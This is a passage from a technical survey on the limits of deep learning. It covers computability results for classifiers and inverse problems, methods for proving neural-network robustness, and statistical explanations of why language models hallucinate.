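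This reply is convincing for a scanner, whose true matrix contains irrational numbers and whose measurements are approximate. It is weaker for image classification, because training photographs are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and a developer wants a network that does well on those exact numbers. The theorem about classifiers would still matter if training in rounded arithmetic acted like a small change to the data, as Bastounis and colleagues argue it sometimes does. But that is a limit on rounded arithmetic, and a program could in principle calculate with the stored numbers exactly.

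Finally, an algorithm's failure to find a minimiser does not mean the resulting network will be fooled. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the loss-minimising weights for a certain small network, but adds that the function the network computes may still be possible to approximate, since very different weights can give nearly the same outputs. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem avoids this gap between weights and outputs because it concerns the outputs on the training examples. But when δ is zero, an algorithm that returns the correct labels without using a network still counts as a failure, because no network of the given architecture could reproduce those labels. The theorem limits what an algorithm can find out about the best network of a fixed size, and leaves open whether another method could classify the examples correctly.

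The connection with adversarial examples is therefore indirect. In the small example, choosing the wrong network gives a wrong answer even when nobody has perturbed the measurement, and that network may be stable. Colbrook and colleagues claim only that their result "helps shed light" on why training produces unstable networks. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, by a different group, is similarly cautious. It accepts that inexact data matter for tomography and concludes that reconstruction networks can be computed under some conditions but not others.

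Bastounis and colleagues' theorem about network size guarantees that a larger network exists that is both accurate and stable. They leave open whether such networks approximately minimise a loss that penalises worst-case errors, as in adversarial training, and if so, whether an efficient algorithm could compute them.

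## Does the limit come from digital hardware?

The limit comes partly from digital hardware, because a digital computer can't store most real numbers exactly. An idealised machine that could store them would solve some problems that no digital computer can solve in general. But it would also need exact data, which no measuring instrument provides.

### Computable functions of real numbers

Holger Boche, Gitta Kutyniok and colleagues study what a Turing machine can compute about functions of real numbers. They begin with computable numbers, such as π and √2, which a program can approximate to any requested precision. Most real numbers are not computable, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

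A function f is computable if a program can turn approximations of x into approximations of f(x). To find f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ, the program works out how precisely it needs x, reads x to that precision and calculates. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) also uses a weaker requirement, Banach-Mazur computability, under which f only has to turn every computable sequence of numbers into another computable sequence. A sequence is computable if a single program can approximate all its members. A function that fails this weaker requirement isn't computable in any of the usual senses.

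Even a very simple classifier fails it. Suppose that the classifier should answer "yes" if x is greater than 0 and "no" otherwise.

1. List all programs. Let xₙ be 2⁻ᵏ if the nth program halts after exactly k steps, and 0 if it never halts.
2. This sequence is computable. To find xₙ to within 2⁻ᵐ, run the nth program for m steps. If it halts at step k, output 2⁻ᵏ. If it is still running, xₙ is either 0 or less than 2⁻ᵐ, so output 0.
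3. The right answer for xₙ is "yes" exactly when the nth program halts.
4. A program that computed the classifier would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

In the earlier argument about the sign of δ, the algorithm received only digits. Here it fails even if it also receives information about how each input was produced.

The difficulty arises only at the boundary, since a program can read the digits of any other x until its sign is clear. But every classifier that gives two different answers on an unbroken range of numbers has such a boundary. If we take two inputs with different labels and keep halving the interval between them, always choosing a half whose ends have different labels, the intervals shrink to a boundary point. If the classifier were computable, this procedure would compute that point. But a program must label the point after reading finitely many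 digits, and some inputs with the other label share those digits, so the program would mislabel them.

A gap between the classes removes the problem. If one class is the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other is the numbers between 2 and 3, a program only has to check whether the input is above or below 1.5. However, if a designer adds a third class for everything that belongs to neither, the gap disappears and the classifier is no longer computable. A program can sometimes separate classes that come arbitrarily close together. For example, it can always tell numbers below 1 from numbers above 1 if 1 itself is not a possible input. Boche and colleagues' statement that no classifier is computable when two of its classes come this close is therefore too strong.

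### Reconstruction, weights and learning

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) apply this theory to image reconstruction in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*. One problem they study, basis pursuit, is to find the x with the smallest ‖x‖₁ for which ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε. They assume that there are fewer measurements than unknowns and that ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1/4. They prove that no computable function has an error below 1/4 for every matrix A of a given shape and every y, even if A and y are limited in size. For minimising λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂, which FIRENETs do approximately, the corresponding lower limit on the error is 1/8, provided λ is a fraction between 0 and 5/4. These results cover every method that runs on a digital computer, not only neural networks.

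The theorem rules out a solver that works for every A. A particular scanner has a particular A, and Boche and colleagues accept that a solver for one fixed problem may exist. In the small example with δ, if δ never changes, then either the program that always outputs (y, 0) or the one that always outputs (0, y/(1 − δ)) is correct, although it may be impossible to find out which. Boche and colleagues also say that the obstacle may be unrelated to the instabilities of present networks.

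*Computability of Optimizers* gives a general reason why algorithms fail on such problems. In some optimisation problems, the best solution jumps by a distance κ even though the data change continuously. An approximate solution with an error below κ/2 would show which side of the jump the data are on. If the data were built like the sequence xₙ, knowing the side would again solve the halting problem.

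The paper applies this to a network with three inputs, three ReLU units and no biases, whose output is the sum of the three units. It has only nine weights to train. With 14 or more training examples, no computable function always gives weights at a distance of less than 4 from weights that minimise the loss. In such problems, the lowest value can be computable even when the solution that attains it is not. A method may therefore converge to the best solution although no program can determine when it is close enough to stop. This is true of Thomas Cover's well-known 1984 method for choosing an investment portfolio.

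A learner may also have to recover a hidden network from examples of its inputs and outputs. A solution exists, since the hidden network is one, but Boche and colleagues prove that no program can always recover the network's function exactly. For every learning program and every number n, there is a network whose function the program fails to reproduce, whichever n examples it receives. They assume a known architecture with at least three units in the first hidden layer, and a nonlinear function σ that is computable and has a finite Lipschitz constant.

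This result applies only if the network must match the training examples exactly. A program could list all networks whose weights are fractions and test each one on the examples. It can never confirm that two real numbers are equal, because they might differ at a digit it hasn't read yet, but it can confirm that they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Boche and colleagues prove that a program can therefore match the training examples to within any fixed tolerance. If there is also a known limit on the size of the weights, the guarantee extends to inputs near the training examples. The theorem about learning is much less of an obstacle than the one about inverse problems, where an error of 1/4 or 1/8 remains.

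### What rounding restores

Practical systems use quantization, which rounds numbers to a fixed grid, such as the multiples of 1/256. Multiplying by 256 turns this grid into the whole numbers, and a program can always check whether two whole numbers are equal. If the hidden network has whole-number weights and inputs, and σ is computable on whole numbers, the program that lists networks will eventually find one that matches every training example exactly. The network it finds may still give wrong outputs on new inputs, because networks that match the same examples can differ elsewhere.

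Every classifier on a bounded grid is computable, because the number of possible inputs is finite and a program could contain a table of all the answers. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which each consist of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values, the table would have about 10^7398 entries, so quantization removes the obstacle in principle but doesn't provide a practical method. On an unbounded grid, some classifiers are still not computable, such as the one that labels the number n according to whether the nth program halts.

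Rounding can also change the problem and its solution, as when a slightly negative δ becomes 0. Boche and colleagues argue that when the original function isn't computable, no algorithm can always determine for which inputs this happens. For a classifier on the real line, this is because whether rounding has preserved the answer is itself a yes-or-no question about a real number, so it has a boundary at which no program can answer it.

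This matters for medical scans, because a body's properties aren't limited to a fixed set of values, but not for stored photographs, whose pixel values are already whole numbers.

### Exact machines and inexact data

*Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) shows that a Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, which calculates with real numbers exactly, can solve basis pursuit for all real A and y and every positive ε. The same holds for minimising λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂².

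The proof turns each problem into one about polynomials. For basis pursuit, it replaces x with w − z, where no entry of w or z is negative. The problem is then to minimise the sum of the entries of w and z, subject to the polynomial inequality ‖A(w − z) − y‖₂² ≤ ε². Alfred Tarski discovered a procedure that decides whether any statement about finitely many real polynomial equations and inequalities is true, even if it contains phrases such as "for all x" or "there is an x". A BSS machine can run this procedure because it needs only exact arithmetic and comparisons. An extension of the procedure finds a minimiser.

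This theorem needs a qualification, because the minimiser can contain a square root. For example, if a scanner measures two of three pixels directly, with y = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the minimiser has the value 1 − 0.1/√2 in both measured pixels. Boche and colleagues themselves point out that a BSS machine can't compute square roots exactly in general. It can still describe the minimiser by polynomial equations and calculate it to any chosen accuracy.

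Square roots are also a problem for BSS machines when the measurements are complex numbers, as in MRI, because the absolute value of a complex number is a square root. Boche and colleagues avoid this by replacing ‖x‖₁ with the sum of the absolute values of the real and imaginary parts. A Turing machine can approximate square roots to any precision, so it is not weaker than a BSS machine in every respect.

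These results are consistent with Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's impossibility theorem, even though that theorem covers BSS machines as well as Turing machines, because the two assume different inputs. In the small example, a BSS machine that receives the exact value of δ compares it with zero and outputs the right solution. If it receives only approximations of δ, it fails in the same way as a Turing machine.

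Quantum computers don't avoid the obstacle either. Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) conclude in *Reliable AI* that some of the limits of digital computers also apply to quantum circuits and quantum Turing machines. A Turing machine can simulate the standard models of quantum computing, though perhaps extremely slowly, so a quantum computer may be faster but can't compute a function that no Turing machine can.

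| Machine | What it receives | Guarantees a correct solution for every allowed δ? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | δ as an exact fraction | yes |
| Turing machine | approximations of δ | no |
| Quantum computer | approximations of δ | no |
| BSS machine | approximations of δ | no |
| BSS machine | any real δ, exactly | yes |

Boche and colleagues object that a BSS machine loses its main strength when its input is inexact. This is a fair point about the machine's power, but a scanner's measurements contain noise whichever machine processes them.

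### Could a real device calculate exactly?

Analogue computers represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Boche and colleagues are interested in neuromorphic hardware, whose design imitates nerve cells and may combine digital and analogue parts. IBM, Intel and Samsung have worked on such hardware, partly because it could use much less energy. Other researchers are trying to compute with living cells. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that no existing device carries out exact arithmetic on real numbers, and that it is unclear whether one could.

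Noise is a strong reason for doubt. If a voltage is reliable to one part in a thousand, it represents δ to only about ten binary digits, and the device can't reliably determine the sign of δ when δ is smaller than the error. A digital program can at least read more digits when they are available. An analogue device would need unlimited precision to get the sign right for every δ. The BSS model is therefore more useful for showing what analogue hardware can't do, since a problem that even an exact machine can't solve is very unlikely to be solvable on a real device.

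### Computability as a legal test

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) propose using computability to assess whether a system could meet legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation. They treat computability as a precondition for trustworthiness in the strict sense of verifiably correct results. If no program can solve a task with a guaranteed bound on its error, no digital system could comply with a law that required such a guarantee. They add that other notions of trustworthiness are easier to satisfy, and that the result depends on how one describes the task mathematically.

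That dependence on the description is a serious weakness in a legal test. The same image classifier, running the same software, fails if the description treats brightness as a real number and passes if the description uses whole numbers from 0 to 255. Passing also proves little about trustworthiness, because every classifier on a bounded grid is computable, including one that labels every peacock a scorpion.

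## Can anyone prove that a given network is robust?

Researchers can prove that a network is robust, but usually only for one input at a time. If the network is small or specially trained, a program can often prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes how the network classifies a particular image. For large networks there is a statistical guarantee, but it covers only very small perturbations and applies to a modified version of the network.

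### When an attack finds nothing

If an attack finds a harmful perturbation, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If it finds none, one may still exist that the attack missed. At the 8/255 budget, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 values, so a single photograph has up to 10^3780 altered versions, and an attack can try only a tiny fraction of them.

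Researchers who publish a defence usually test it against the attacks they know, but a later attacker can study the defence and design a new attack against it. Several entries on RobustBench lost part of their score this way. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues cites Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, who says that defences published at leading conferences have been surprisingly easy to overcome. In 2024 he broke one, called SABRE, by correcting a single line of its code.

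### Two cases for every unit

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed perturbation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a search for an input in the allowed range that makes the network's output break a stated rule. If a program can show that no such input exists, the rule holds throughout that range.

For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that quickly solved every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In slightly simplified form, each input is 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and each condition of the form "a or b or c" becomes a unit that computes max{0, 1 − a − b − c}. The unit outputs 0 if at least one of the three is true and 1 if all are false. The network adds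 up these outputs, so its total is 0 only when the inputs satisfy every condition. Anyone who can determine whether the network ever outputs 0 can therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU function, which gives every unit two cases, depending on whether its sum is positive. Once a program fixes the case for every unit, the network is linear, and a standard solver can quickly check whether any input breaks the rule. But if 50 units could be in either case within the allowed range, there are 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

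This is the worst case, and many combinations are impossible or irrelevant. Reluplex splits a unit into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

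### Bounds that replace cases

Current tools avoid most of the splitting by bound propagation, which computes a range for every unit from the ranges of the units before it. Take a network with two inputs and the score

max{0, x₁ + x₂} − max{0, x₁ − x₂},

where a positive score means class A. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1. If an attacker can change each input by 0.1, then x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which proves that the label can't change.

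With a budget of 0.3, the same calculation fails to prove that the label is safe. The first sum is now between 0.9 and 2.1 and the second between −0.1 and 1.1, so the lower bound on the score is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. This bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of one unit with the largest value of the other, which no single input produces. Only the second sum can be either positive or negative, so the program checks the two cases separately. If the sum is positive, the score simplifies to 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is negative, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The score is positive in both cases, so the label is safe.

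This combination of bounds and splitting is called branch and bound, and the best tools in an annual contest are based on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives these results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A question counts as settled if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit.

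| Networks | Adjustable constants | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a proof is. Some of the VGG16 questions let only one pixel change, although others let all 150,528 numbers in the image change. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are harder to verify, and the ones in this test are far smaller than those in ordinary use. The shares for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers understate what the tools can do, because the test designers left out images that a simple method could verify.

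A verifier can also measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is a lower limit on the network's robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit. One of the contest's tests uses networks from certified training, which favours bounds that are easy to prove. At the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, one of these networks has 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on 1.34% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The leading RobustBench network scores 73.71% under attack, but nobody has proved how much of that score would hold under a better attack. For now, developers have to choose between a network with a good test score and one with a much lower but proven score.

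At the smaller budget of 2/255, slow proofs can leave it unclear which network is more robust. A standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and a wider version has 60.28%. But with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 6.58% of the images undecided for the standard network and 14.33% for the wider one. The true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network could be the more robust.

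Verifiers are programs, and they have faults too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the contest gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, which its developers wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude in two months, gave none. These counts can miss errors, because the judges accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The designers of the transformer test had already removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the test may not expose faulty proofs. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

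Rounding is another reason a correct proof of robustness may not hold for the deployed network. Many verifiers analyze a version of the network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Close to a decision boundary, the two can give different answers.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2019 paper, analyses the following procedure.

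1. Make many copies of the image and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Output the most common label, A.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p_A on the probability that a noisy copy receives label A, and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other label.
5. If p_A is larger than p_B, certify that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below R changes the result of the vote, where

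R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The reason is easy to see when there are only two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 90% of the cloud lies in the region that the network labels A. Perturbing the image moves the whole cloud. Of all regions that contain 90% of the cloud, a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the movement loses the most. This boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the original image. Even in this worst case, more than half of the cloud stays in region A until the image has moved that far, so A still wins the vote.

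The argument depends only on the votes, so it holds for a network of any size and design. However, it certifies only the vote, and the original network may still be fragile. Each answer requires thousands of runs of the network, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong because the program estimates p_A from a sample.

The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, a program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9993, so R can't exceed 3.2σ. Such a limit explains the sudden drops in the results for handwritten digits in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). With σ = 0.25, basic smoothing certifies 69.0% of the digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 70.6% at radius 1, 23.8% at 1.5 and none at 1.75.

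More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the 2019 paper certified 49% of the test images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before an existing classifier labelled each copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same design, with a classifier that labels 88.6% of unaltered images correctly.

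A radius of 0.5 is very small for such images. A 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and a change of that length spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step. RobustBench's limit for ImageNet lets every number change by up to 4/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 6.1. To certify that length when 99% of the copies agree, σ would have to be about 2.6. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide almost all of the picture.

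No calculation from the same votes can guarantee a larger change per number, because the region that the network labels A might be a half-space whose boundary is reached fastest by changing every number equally. With R = 0.64, changing every number by 0.64/388, or about 0.0017, would then reach the boundary. For a fixed R, the guaranteed change per number therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions.

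### Certified examples and future inputs

Developers usually run attacks and verifiers on data they already have. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove that developers may be unable to tell from a network's accuracy on such data whether it is stable. For certain data distributions, two networks with the same architecture can both label all training and test examples correctly, although one is unstable on nearly half of those examples and the other is stable on all of them. The two networks' weights and biases can be arbitrarily close.

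Two classifiers with almost the same constants can differ in robustness. Suppose a classifier with a single input x answers "yes" when wx ≤ b, and the data consist of x = 1, labelled "yes", and x = 2, labelled "no". With w = 0.001 and b = 0.001, the boundary is exactly at 1, so the slightest increase changes the answer for the first example. With b = 0.0011, the boundary is at 1.1, and the same example withstands any increase up to 0.1. Both classifiers label both examples correctly, and their constants differ by only 0.0001. Dividing w and b by a million in both classifiers makes the difference a million times smaller but leaves every answer the same. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to how similarly two networks behave, and keeping the weights small doesn't guarantee stability.

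In the theorem, the unstable network answers 1 inside a cube in n dimensions and 0 outside it, and about half the data lie exactly on the cube's corners. A tiny random perturbation moves such a point out of the cube unless it moves all n coordinates inward, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Test accuracy can't distinguish the two networks, but adding slight random noise to the test data would quickly reveal the unstable one. Bastounis and colleagues also suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy, but point out that checking all perturbations can take too much computation in high dimensions.

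By the same theorem, a network can pass every check on the available data and fail later. For certain distributions, a network is stable on all M training and test examples with probability (1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ, but unstable on a new example with probability k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k is the number of corners at which it fails. With n = 20, k = 1,000 and M = 1,000, every available example passes with 62% probability, while about one in 2,100 new examples is unstable. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

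Exhaustive testing is necessary only to rule out rare failures altogether. If 1,000 randomly chosen examples all pass, and future examples come from the same source, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, however many dimensions the inputs have. That is enough for many uses. Where it isn't, an operator who has time can run a verifier on each new input and treat any answer without a certificate as unreliable.

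### Outside the specification

A certificate covers only the changes that its designer described. A proof for the 8/255 budget doesn't apply to fog, a rotated picture or a shift of a few pixels. Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if someone describes them mathematically, but the proven ranges may be tiny. One test in the 2026 contest concerns a camera that moves while it photographs an indoor scene. The winner settled 99 of the test's 100 questions, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

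A stability certificate also does not show that an answer is right. In image tests, certified accuracy can count only correct answers because people have already labelled the pictures. A new image has no such label, so a verifier can prove that the network's answer "scorpion" is stable but not that the picture shows a scorpion.

This gap is much wider for language models. The contest includes a language test in which a small network reads a sentence as a list of 30 numbers and sorts it into one of two classes. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The test's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers, and asked for a proof that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for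 the other 662, though a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

Truthfulness has no comparable specification. It would need a formula that determines which texts are true answers to each question, and nobody can write one for open-ended questions. At most, a verifier could prove that a model gives the same answer to every listed phrasing of a question, but that answer could still be a hallucination.

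## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Language models state falsehoods partly because some facts are too rare in the training text for any method to learn, and partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Statistical theory predicts roughly how often a model will err on such facts after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but existing models respond poorly when the prompt includes the penalty for a wrong answer.

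In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that occur only once

The first stage of training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next, not for telling the truth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind from the same probabilities will produce mostly false ones, because nearly every combination of person, food, place and day is untrue. The paper calls such facts arbitrary because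 no rule determines them. It is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523, and a model can work this out even if it never occurred in training.

To predict the error rate, one needs to know how much of the text people write concerns arbitrary facts that the training data don't contain. Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953: it is the share of the samples that occur exactly once. To see why, take one of n samples out and treat it as new. It is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when it occurred once. In formulas, if fact i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of once-seen samples is

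Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

and the expected probability that the next sample is a fact not yet seen is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The two differ by at most 1/n.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated nowhere else in the text. About 20% of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A model that imitates the text well will make about 20% of its own birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, so it can only spread its probability over all 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong for any given person. About 19.9% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

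The model can memorise birthdays that appear in its training data, such as Einstein's, and make no mistakes about them, but a date it gives for someone missing from that data is wrong 99.7% of the time.

### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group the pieces of information that a language model generates with about the same probability, and require that each group have the same average probability in real text. The requirement is weak, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day meets it. A model that invents dates for unknown people can be perfectly calibrated.

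The theorem also assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that none contains a falsehood. After training, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in real text. Then for any learning method, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

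where F is the number of true statements, H is the number of plausible false ones and n is the number of training documents. For lunches or citations, F/H is tiny. For birthdays it is 1/364, so that term alone is 0.82 and the guarantee is empty, however many documents there are. The correction is larger still if some unseen facts are more common in text than others. In that case, as *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, it grows in proportion to n.

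The bound does not explain errors about facts that occur many times in the training data. Most books and articles appear in many catalogues and reference lists, so invented citations need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possibility.

In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once. When they deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the hallucination rate halved in some cases. So in a controlled setting, a developer can trade calibration for fewer falsehoods, as the theorem allows.

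### From writing valid text to recognising it

Kalai and colleagues (2025) derive a more general bound by comparing the task of writing valid text with that of recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from V. Each text in the recognition test has a 50% chance of coming from the same source as the training text and a 50% chance of being an error from E, with all errors equally likely to be picked. Any language model can be used to classify these texts by counting a text as valid when the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

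Let A be the set of texts that the test-taker accepts and B the set that it rejects. Let p denote probabilities in the training source and q those given by the model.

1. An error in A is a text that the test-taker wrongly accepts. The examiner picks it with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. The model therefore generates errors from A at least twice as often as the test-taker wrongly accepts one.
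2. A valid text in B is wrongly rejected. This happens with probability p(B)/2, because the examiner uses the training source half the time and that source contains only valid texts.
3. Let δ be the difference between q(B) and p(B), ignoring its sign. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. No more than |V| valid texts share in this, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors in B therefore have a total probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.
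4. Adding the errors from A and B gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

When the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.

The term δ measures calibration at a single threshold, and ordinary training tends to make it small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the training loss changes at the rate q(A) − p(A), which equals δ or −δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change of s in the right direction lowers the loss, so training that can make this adjustment will remove the difference.

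The birthday example follows from this inequality. If 20% of the questions concern people missing from the training data, the test-taker can only guess on those and gets half of them wrong, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The error rate is therefore at least 20% − 0.5% − δ.

Allowing for chance in the training sample, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

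error rate ≥ s₁ − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s₁ is the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once. For N = 1,000 the sampling term is 2.4, so 20% is only the expected error rate in the example and not a guarantee. With the same share of once-seen birthdays and δ = 0, the guaranteed rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. It can't rise much above 20%, because they also describe a calibrated method whose error rate exceeds s₁ by at most 13/√N.

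The inequality doesn't depend on the network's design or on whether it produces one word at a time. It also applies to errors that more data would not fix. One old type of model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", and it gets at least half of such cases wrong. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

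The inequality gives only a lower bound, so the true error rate can be far higher. A model that repeats one popular myth in 10% of its output would misclassify only one of the many possible errors in the recognition test, so the bound would be close to zero.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the inequality because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text nearly always gives an answer, the model's δ is close to 1. The bound therefore applies to models that have been through only the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

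### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could move a model away from imitating text and towards abstaining when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing instead. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. The expected score of a guess therefore equals its probability of being right. Even a random date for an unknown birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the score for abstaining.

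Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a partly false answer. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will prefer the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues think a few special tests for hallucination would not change this as long as the best-known tests reward guessing. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

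They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average, one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, and at 75% answering and abstaining are equally good. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

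Some school and university entrance exams already deduct points for wrong answers. The new parts of the proposal are to state the target in the question itself and to do this in the best-known tests. If the penalty is unstated, no single model is best, just as the choice between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Once it is stated, a single model could be best at every target by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing accuracy and errors at different targets, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

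The 2025 paper's argument is about incentives, and it includes no experiment in which a developer changes the scoring and measures the effect on training. Fair scoring also doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, which gives 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one.

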